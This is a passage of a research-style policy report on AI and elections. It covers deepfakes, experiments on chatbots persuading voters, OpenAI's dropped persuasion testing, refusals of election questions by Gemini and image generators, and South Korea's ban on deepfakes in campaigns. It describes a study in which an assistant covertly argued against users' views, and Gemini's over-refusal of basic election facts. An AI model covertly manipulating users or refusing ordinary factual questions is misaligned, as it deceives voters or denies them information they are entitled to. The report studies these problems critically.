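Cases in which politicians dismiss real recordings as deepfakes are harder to count, because there is no fake to find. Evidence that politicians gain from this tactic, a benefit known as the liar's dividend, is limited. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites research in which the tactic had some effect, but found no systematic evidence that it had reshaped a major political story. Supporters tend to accept a denial from their own side whatever the excuse. Independent evidence can also help rebut a false claim of fakery. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that when Trump said Harris had faked a crowd, thousands of people had been there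 and journalists had taken their own photographs. A private conversation with one recording and no witnesses would be much easier to deny.

Ordinary people also made false accusations of AI use, sometimes with no politician prompting them. Some Americans claimed that Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake because his skin looked unnatural. In Britain, a candidate received online abuse after people decided that he didn't exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited.

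It is less clear whether AI has reduced trust more widely. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. But they saw only one short clip, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted. An analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are generally good at spotting false news but too suspicious of true news. More warnings about fakes could make them more suspicious still.

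"AI panic is itself a democracy problem," Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at an event that Harvard's Ash Center reported on. Simon and Altay worry that exaggerated fears could reduce satisfaction with democracy and lead governments to restrict legitimate speech. A company that publicly delays a model to protect an election could add to this alarm, particularly if it doesn't explain which harm it expects the delay to prevent.

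## Experiments on whether chatbots change votes

Counts of AI fakes leave out conversations with chatbots. If a voter asks a chatbot about a tax proposal and ends up preferring another candidate, journalists have no fake to find, and usually only the voter and the chatbot's operator can see the exchange. The company's product persuaded the voter directly, without anyone using it to make a fake.

Labels and AI detectors are little use against persuasion by chatbots, because users already know that the words come from AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that research has not found AI labels to make messages less persuasive. A fact-check would not catch a one-sided selection of true facts.

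In principle, a release hold works better against the risk of chatbots changing votes than against deepfakes, because the company decides when voters get the chatbot. Whether a hold is worth it depends on how many votes chatbots can change and how much more persuasive the newest one is than the ones people already use.

### Two large studies from December 2025

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published the better-known study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in Nature. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate each person's chatbot supported, so they could attribute differences between the two groups to the conversations. They told the model to stay polite and factual and to tailor its arguments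 to what the person cared about.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that Nature published with the study, reports that support for the candidate the chatbot favoured rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than people who already leaned toward the candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes of chat. That is several times the usual effect of a political advertisement, but David Rand, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that the overall shift was "not a huge effect".

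The effects were larger where people probably had weaker opinions. In Massachusetts, a similar experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than ten points. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where voters who had opposed a candidate moved by about ten points.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in every country they made more false claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. Nature Asia points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to ordinary life.

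The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average.

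The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Part of this effect came from conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it about 3 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Giving the models personal information to tailor their messages added less than half a point, although many people had expected AI to persuade this way. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

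The extra claims were often wrong. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims across the whole study as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what convinced people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims so quickly.

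Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### What later experiments added

The large effects have held up in newer experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and compared the chatbots with human campaigning. A 30- to 60-second video in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots arguing for the same policy raised it by 20.3 points on average. Both numbers are high because the researchers asked people for their views immediately afterwards, so the gap between them is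 more informative than either alone.

In the Science study, telling chatbots to argue with facts made them more persuasive, but Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people, including professional canvassers and world champion debaters. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed, so it seems to have come from the amount of information AI can deliver in a few minutes.

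In the follow-up survey, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the spring will therefore have little effect on an autumn vote unless other conversations reinforce it.

All these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving an argument and accepting it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step, but even a campaign with a highly persuasive chatbot still has to get voters to talk to it. The paper concluded that this difficulty kept the threat to democracies low at the time.

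Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, from August to late September 2026. In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

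Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the answers are treated as yes-or-no votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign shifted about 1% of people and the open conversation about 21%. The 1% estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero or nearly four percentage points.

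The secret campaign did badly partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The people who did hear the arguments weren't persuaded much either, perhaps because a passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets is much weaker than a long argument. Some of them also noticed, and were more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, which hurts a company that sells subscriptions.

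This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could quietly tilt an election through its chatbot. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a company willing to train a model for persuasion might have a larger effect.

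The study is less reassuring about voters who bring up politics themselves, because their conversations are closer to the open one that moved 21% of people. Such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ask about the election could be higher than these shares of conversations, because someone who asks a chatbot a hundred questions in a month may mention the election only once.

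In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who co-wrote *Don't Panic (Yet)*, worries less about election results than about a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

### From points on a scale to votes

A 3-point shift on a 0–100 scale changes someone's vote only if it moves them across the middle. Someone who moves from 10 to 13 still strongly prefers the same candidate. The share of people who change their vote therefore depends on how many started close to the middle, and need not be 3%.

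If voters are spread evenly along the scale and everyone moves 3 points toward the same candidate, 3% of them cross the midpoint. In a polarised country, perhaps only 4% of voters are between 40 and 60. If that 4% is evenly spread, the same shift moves 0.6% of all voters across the midpoint.

A modest shift in attitude can also change many yes-or-no answers. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of its length, but changed the yes-or-no answer of 21% of them. Many people were presumably close to the line between yes and no on a policy they had rarely thought about. Ballot measures on unfamiliar subjects are therefore probably more vulnerable to chatbot persuasion than presidential elections, which fits Lin and colleagues' results in Massachusetts.

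Even a yes-or-no answer in a survey can differ from how a person later votes. People may tell researchers what the researchers seem to want to hear, and they will also hear from the other side before election day.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and it switches 2% of them from candidate A to candidate B. That is 0.1% of all voters. Each of them takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin between the candidates changes by twice as much, 0.2 percentage points. In general, if *e* is the share of voters who have the conversation and *s* is the share of those who switch:

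change in margin = 2 × *e* × *s*

The table shows the change in the margin, in percentage points, for other hypothetical values.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | 0.5% of them switch | 2% switch | 10% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Some real elections have been close enough for the smaller numbers to matter. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, or about 0.009 points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points, slightly more than the 0.2 in the example. Poland's 2025 presidential runoff had a wider margin of 1.8 points. If 5% of voters had had the conversation, the chatbot would have needed to switch about 18% of them to the losing candidate to overturn the result.

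The formula counts net switches, so if one popular chatbot favours A and another favours B, much of the effect cancels out. A single company with a large market share is therefore a bigger concern than several campaigns with rival chatbots. Suppose 20% of voters used an assistant that secretly favoured one side, and it had the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated for their yes-or-no question. The margin would move by 0.4 points, enough to reverse Georgia's result. One point is probably too high for a presidential race, where fewer people are undecided than on basic income.

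The effect also depends on when the conversation happens. If changes in votes fade as changes in attitudes did in Lin and colleagues' study, only a third of the people who switched a month before the election would still vote for B, and the 0.2 points in the example would shrink to about 0.07. This is a good reason to pay particular attention to what chatbots tell voters in the last few weeks, whether the models are old or new.

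### How much depends on the newest model

A hold before an election makes most sense if each new model is much more persuasive than the last. There is some evidence for this. In the Science study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that recent gains in general ability have substantially increased persuasiveness. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which an older model, Claude 3.5, did no better than campaign advertisements.

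Their own data suggest that the gain from one generation to the next is modest. They ran one experiment in August 2025 and another that November, after several companies had released new models. Both included Grok 4, so the other models can be compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 beat Grok by 3.2 points in August, and Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 6.0 in November. GPT-4.1 was 1 point behind Grok in August, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead in November. The comparison is rough because some of the improvement may be chance and the second experiment also had chatbots argue on both sides of the issue.

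A model's age is also a poor guide to how persuasive it is. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the strongest persuaders in the contest with human experts were Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, ranked above GPT-5.4, released in 2026.

Training after the main model is built can affect persuasiveness more than model size does. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, a larger gain than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI released the later version as an update to a product already in use, so a rule that applied only to new models would not have covered it.

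Outsiders can do some of this training themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model trained to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the small model generated at least twelve replies and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that even people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the big companies' safeguards.

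That is probably right in the long run, but the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could provide, and it had learned from more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants. A well-funded campaign or a government could afford to collect the same data and train an open-weight model to choose replies, but someone acting alone would find it much harder.

Ordinary chatbots were already more persuasive than advertisements, so for most purposes nobody would need to train one specially to persuade. If a company held back a new model for five weeks before an election, voters would keep using the old one, and the delay would prevent only the few extra points of persuasion per conversation that the new model adds. Using the example above, suppose the new model would switch 2.5% of the people who talk to it and the old one switches 2%. If 5% of voters had the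 conversation, holding back the new model would change the margin by 0.05 points.

A company can also change what a chatbot argues without releasing a new model. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of what companies could do by changing a chatbot's instructions. They suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. Such an audit could run daily in the weeks before a vote, and it would catch changes in instructions, updates and new models without delaying any release.

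### OpenAI's decision to stop testing for persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework listed persuasion among the dangers to assess before releasing a model, and the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In theory, OpenAI could have withheld an overly persuasive model at any time of year. The revised framework dropped persuasion. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used them after release.

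A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought this was reasonable. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its risk is vaguer than a risk such as helping someone carry out a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good, since chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories.

Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called OpenAI's change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change in the same document, which removed the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular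 purpose). His objection wasn't specifically about elections, but the GPT-4o results suggest that further training can make a model considerably more persuasive.

The experiments published since then give each side some support. Velez and colleagues' results favour monitoring, because how often people have political conversations matters at least as much as how persuasive each one is, and a company can measure that frequency only after release. OpenAI can also suspend a campaign that breaks its rules, but those rules don't bind anyone who uses an open-weight model, and they don't address a bias in ChatGPT itself. Voters can't easily protect themselves. In the 2026 contest with human experts, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

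Chen and colleagues ranked four leading models by persuasiveness in one experiment with 6,157 people. A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford to repeat it before a launch, which seems to weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release. Deciding what score should stop a release is much harder, because nobody can confidently convert points on a survey scale into votes. Still, a company considering a hold before an election would at least want to know whether the new model is more persuasive than the one it would replace, and it can only find out by testing.

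## Refusing election requests: Google's Gemini and OpenAI's image tools

A company can also release a model on schedule and have it refuse certain election requests. In 2024, Google stopped its chatbot from answering questions about elections, and OpenAI's image generator refused to depict politicians. People could still use both products for everything else, so these guardrails restricted users much less than a release hold would have. They still denied help to the people who made those requests, most of whom presumably had ordinary questions and harmless reasons.

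### Google's block on election questions

Google announced in December 2023 that it would "restrict the types of election-related queries" that its chatbot, then called Bard, and its experimental AI search would answer, as quoted in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024). Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024 and applied the restrictions in India in March. During the year it extended them to other countries and products, including the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

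NBC News' *AI chatbots got questions about the 2024 election wrong* describes how Gemini and ChatGPT responded to three test questions. Gemini replied to all three with "I'm still learning to answer this question" and suggested a Google search. ChatGPT got two right on repeated tries, but its answers about same-day voter registration in Pennsylvania changed each time, and some were wrong. Voters were therefore better off with ChatGPT except on the registration question, where Gemini's refusal was safer.

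The block did not necessarily cover other companies' apps built on Google's model. Angwin and colleagues tested Gemini in January 2024 through the interface that developers use, and it answered election questions at length, often wrongly. Google told them this version might behave differently from its own chatbot. Anthropic was adding a pop-up to Claude that directs voters to an outside website, but it likewise said the pop-up would not appear in developers' apps.

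In March 2025, months after the US election, Gemini was still declining some questions as basic as who the president and vice-president were. This is *over-refusal*, in which a system turns down requests it could have answered safely. Broad filters often cause it. A filter that matches politicians' names, for example, will block a simple factual question along with a request to predict the winner.

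By June 2026, Gemini was answering election questions again, and so was AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google search. Google's default search still left out AI text for such questions, according to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). Bernard calls this Google's old policy, but Google had not applied it continuously. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, a US group that works on election administration, collected Google's AI summaries on voting in September 2025 and late January 2026. Around 2 February, Google began replacing them with lists of links. The average response had been about 225 words, and the new ones had nine words of text. Summaries came back on a few later days and then disappeared again.

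States United asked Google's AI why this happened, and its answer mentioned both accuracy and making search more profitable. A chatbot's explanation of its maker's motives is weak evidence, so Google's reason is unclear. One sensible reason for treating the products differently is that people choose to open Gemini, while search summaries, like the Grok news summaries that X held back in Europe, reach all users.

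### What OpenAI's 250,000 refusals show

On 8 November 2024, three days after the US vote, OpenAI (2024) updated its statement on that year's elections with an early estimate that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, JD Vance or Tim Walz in the month before election day. *ChatGPT blocked 250,000 AI image requests of US election candidates* (Desmarais, 2024) described these as requests for deepfakes, which goes further than the evidence. According to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024), OpenAI said the refusal covered all real people, so the figure would presumably include any harmless requests too.

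The figure shows that many people wanted such pictures and that the guardrail was working on a large scale, at roughly 8,000 refusals a day. It doesn't show how many people made the requests, because one person could try ten wordings in a row. It also doesn't show how many wanted to deceive anyone, or how many then got their picture from Grok, which had accepted every prompt about the US candidates in NewsGuard's test that August.

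Refusal counts also leave out prompt rewriting, a second guardrail that probably had more effect. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) tested three image services every week from August to November 2024, using 400 image requests based on 200 news headlines about eight politicians. OpenAI's developer interface blocked only 17% of the requests and rewrote the rest before passing them to the image generator. Only about 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name. For example, a request for Tim Walz campaigning became a request for an energetic "Caucasian male politician".

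Rewriting a request has an advantage over refusing it, because a user can still get an illustration of a campaign rally but not a fake of Walz. The outright blocks were much less predictable. Greene and colleagues wrote two versions of each request with the same meaning, and when OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only 25% of the time.

Stability AI, the second company in the study, used something close to an election window. It blocked almost no requests until late October, about two weeks before the vote, when it began blocking 64% of them, and 96% of those involving politicians on the presidential tickets. The heavier blocking ended two weeks after the election. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's stated policy that would explain it.

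A forger could have avoided this window by making the images in September and saving them. The third service, StarryAI, blocked none of its 7,200 requests. It was running a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model that Stability AI had published. Stability AI had therefore restricted its own website and interface while a version of its model remained available elsewhere without restrictions.

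In March 2025, OpenAI ended its general refusal to depict public figures when it launched a new image generator that could depict adult public figures unless they opted out.

### How often chatbots get voting questions wrong

Google's block was easy to defend when it began. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They tested five leading models on 26 questions that voters might ask and rated the 130 answers. Angwin and colleagues report that a majority of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

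Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Four of the five models wrongly gave a registration deadline in Nevada weeks before an election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Meta's Llama 2 gave the false answer that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. When someone asked Gemini where to vote in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, the answer was that no voting precinct existed with that postal code.

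OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one inaccurate answer in five. Its answers about polling places were accurate because it declined to list addresses and linked to official sites instead. The sample was small, and Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because it tested developer versions of the models. But Democracy Reporting International also found that none of the four most popular chatbots gave reliable answers about voting in the 2024 European Parliament elections. It pointed out that a wrong answer can deter people from voting by making it sound more complicated than it is.

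The largest later test came in October 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close US races for *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers contained something outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. More than half of the faulty answers were therefore unlikely to stop anyone from voting.

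Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

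In June 2026, for a smaller study called *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states. Many errors came from rules that had changed. Five of the six models answered that Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a ballot, when the 2026 rule was five calendar days. All six, in at least one language, answered that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just for a missing or wrong date, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Meta's model twice put election day on 4 November, a day late. Answers that cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched the web, were complete only a third of the time.

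Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher error rate in another test, by Forum AI, while States United found no errors early in the year.

| Source | When | Answers tested | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | 130 on elections, from five models | 51% |
| States United | Autumn 2025 | 497 on registration and election dates | 7–8% |
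| States United | January–February 2026 | 402 on a wider range of voter questions | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | Forum AI's questions on elections | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 900 in English on voting in ten states | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Sample of answers on how to vote | 13.9% |

The 2026 figures differ so much mainly because the tests differed. States United asked simple questions, such as when the primary was, and some of its 402 responses were lists of links, which contain few claims that could be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed. Accurate answers can also leave out information voters need. ChatGPT made no factual errors in States United's second round, but it left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

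These tests make it unlikely that chatbots still get half of all answers wrong, though they don't measure exactly how much chatbots have improved since 2024. If newer models are usually more accurate, release holds also have the drawback of keeping voters on a version that makes more mistakes.

### Weighing a refusal against a wrong answer

Some people who get no answer from a chatbot will give up or find something false elsewhere. If those outcomes are as bad as being misled by the chatbot, refusing helps only when fewer people end up that way than the chatbot would have misled.

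If *m* is the 5.9% from October 2026, a refusal does more harm than good when more than about one person in 17 fails to find the right answer elsewhere. A wrong deadline may be worse than none, because the voter stops looking. If it is twice as bad, the threshold rises to about one in eight. Nobody seems to have measured *g*, the share who fail to find the answer, but it surely depends on what the refusal offers instead. A link to an official source should keep it lower than a bare apology would.

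Questions about policies and candidates need a separate answer because the usual alternative to asking a chatbot is using a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Britain. Its 1,147 participants researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

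On the topics they researched, people in both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and they improved by almost the same amount. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the task, compared with 20 for the search group. In a second trial, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter people's existing views made no difference to what participants believed. Other experiments have found large persuasion effects, and the results may differ because these participants were checking facts rather than discussing an opinion.

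The AI Security Institute, a government body, summarizes its own study in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, which concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. But the study didn't test questions about how to vote, where an error does the most direct damage, and it covered one country and a few models.

In two US experiments reported in *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that ChatGPT users learned about as much as Google users, and more than people with no help. If a search engine teaches people just as much, then a chatbot that refuses and sends them to search mainly hurts those who don't go on to search. The others lose only a couple of minutes.

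Chatbots may be most useful when voters have little information about their choices. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot, BallotBot, that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. Its users did 18% better than a control group on questions that required reading further into the guide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT which candidates in Georgia's May primary were the most libertarian. Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, and a search engine rarely answers such a question directly.

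Ballot measures are also where chatbots have changed the most minds in persuasion experiments. Blocking questions about them would remove some of the most useful answers along with some of the most influential ones.

### Why companies count refusals as bias

OpenAI and Anthropic now test their models for political bias, and both mark them down for refusing to discuss certain political topics. Bernard thinks a refusal is obviously a form of bias only to people who see the issue as one of free speech and censorship. He notes that AI companies have been defending themselves against accusations from the American right that their models are biased against conservatives.

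AI models rarely refuse election requests evenly. Gemini discussed whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, in an answer that angered India's government, but when a user asked the same about Donald Trump, it suggested a Google search. Each response might be defensible alone, but together they treat two politicians differently. Even a uniform block could favour well-known candidates, because their challengers have more to gain from voters who look them up.

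Answering every question doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study of about 16 million chatbot responses during the 2024 campaign. After Harris replaced Biden as the candidate, the chatbots associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and associated Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution that the change of candidate may not have caused these shifts.

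Spanish speakers get more refusals and worse answers. In the October 2026 analysis, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A company that measures refusals only in English would miss this difference. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. Most of that gap came from omissions, such as a missing deadline. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* had already reported in 2024 that most of the models it tested did worse in Spanish.

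However, counting refusals as bias can do harm if it pushes a company to let its model guess. GPT-4 was right not to list polling places in 2024, and penalising it for that would have made it worse. It would make more sense to count refusals on political arguments, where a model can describe several views fairly, and to leave out questions whose answers depend on a voter's address. Recommending candidates is a separate issue, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR just before the midterms that chatbots were doing it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed candidates to vote for when pushed.

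### Sending voters to official sites

A company can also have its chatbot send people to whoever is responsible for the information, rather than refuse or answer. OpenAI promised in January 2024 to direct American voters to CanIVote.org, and before that year's European elections it began sending ChatGPT users to the European Parliament's official site. When the American results came in, it referred two million queries to news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The Decoder thought this raised doubts about how far people could trust ChatGPT on other subjects. That is a fair worry, but few other subjects change by the minute as vote counts do.

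In 2026, OpenAI arranged to draw voting information directly from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. Anthropic shows a banner beside Claude's answers that links to the same group's TurboVote service and warns that Claude's information may be out of date. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) argues that chatbots can only be as reliable as the information they use. Democracy Works has an interest in this argument because it supplies that information, but the outdated Arizona and Pennsylvania answers support it.

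A banner has an advantage over a link written by the model, because it appears even if the model gets the answer wrong or omits an official source. Models often omit one. In January 2024, none of GPT-4's answers in the expert test mentioned CanIVote.org. Two years later, States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. Google's summaries had mentioned one 56% of the time. Its lists of links contained more links than the summaries did, but never singled out a state election site.

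Referring people to official sources is least helpful to those whom chatbots already serve worst. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, according to Innovating for the Public Good. De la Fuente and colleagues also warn that companies tend to arrange these partnerships for major national elections, which leaves out primaries, local races and votes in other years. They want companies to maintain the partnerships all year and election officials to take down old pages that a chatbot could mistake for current rules.

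## Time-limited bans on AI campaign content in South Korea and Brazil

A company's guardrails apply only to its own tools, so a forger can switch to another. South Korea and Brazil restrict what people may publish, whichever tool they use, and both tighten their rules as a vote approaches. South Korea bans realistic AI campaign material for 90 days before an election. Brazil bans new AI content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image or voice, even if labeled, for about four days around the vote.

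### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korean politicians used deepfakes in their campaigns before banning them. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's party introduced an AI avatar of him that gave cheeky answers to questions and became popular with voters in their 20s and 30s. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that some of the party's candidates in the 2022 local elections then used an avatar to make it look as if Yoon had endorsed them. The National Election Commission could do little because the law set no punishment.

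A parliamentary committee took up the issue in November 2023. It first leaned towards allowing labelled AI material, and some members hoped AI would make campaigns cheaper. Then Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads Yoon's old party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The committee settled on a complete ban in the last 90 days before an election and labels at other times, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. Members had discussed a 60-day law in California, but the 90 days matched an older Korean rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own work before a general election. The length therefore doesn't rest on evidence about how long a fake does damage or how long a correction takes to spread.

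Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act forbids anyone to make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for election campaigning. The translation is from Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025). The penalty, which also applies to people who only share a clip, is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $34,000). The ban applies even if the content is true, carries a label, or was agreed to by the person shown.

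The commission interprets "difficult to distinguish" broadly. In April 2025 it told web portals and chatbot companies that even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding counts as a violation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Later that month it also warned ordinary voters that offences include posting a cloned voice or fake image of a candidate they support along with a recommendation, according to 한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*.

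Voters can't easily tell what the law allows. The National Election Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook on election law, cautions that even conduct it lists as permitted may be illegal, depending on who does it, when and why, and gives a phone number for people who are unsure.

### How the commission finds and removes posts

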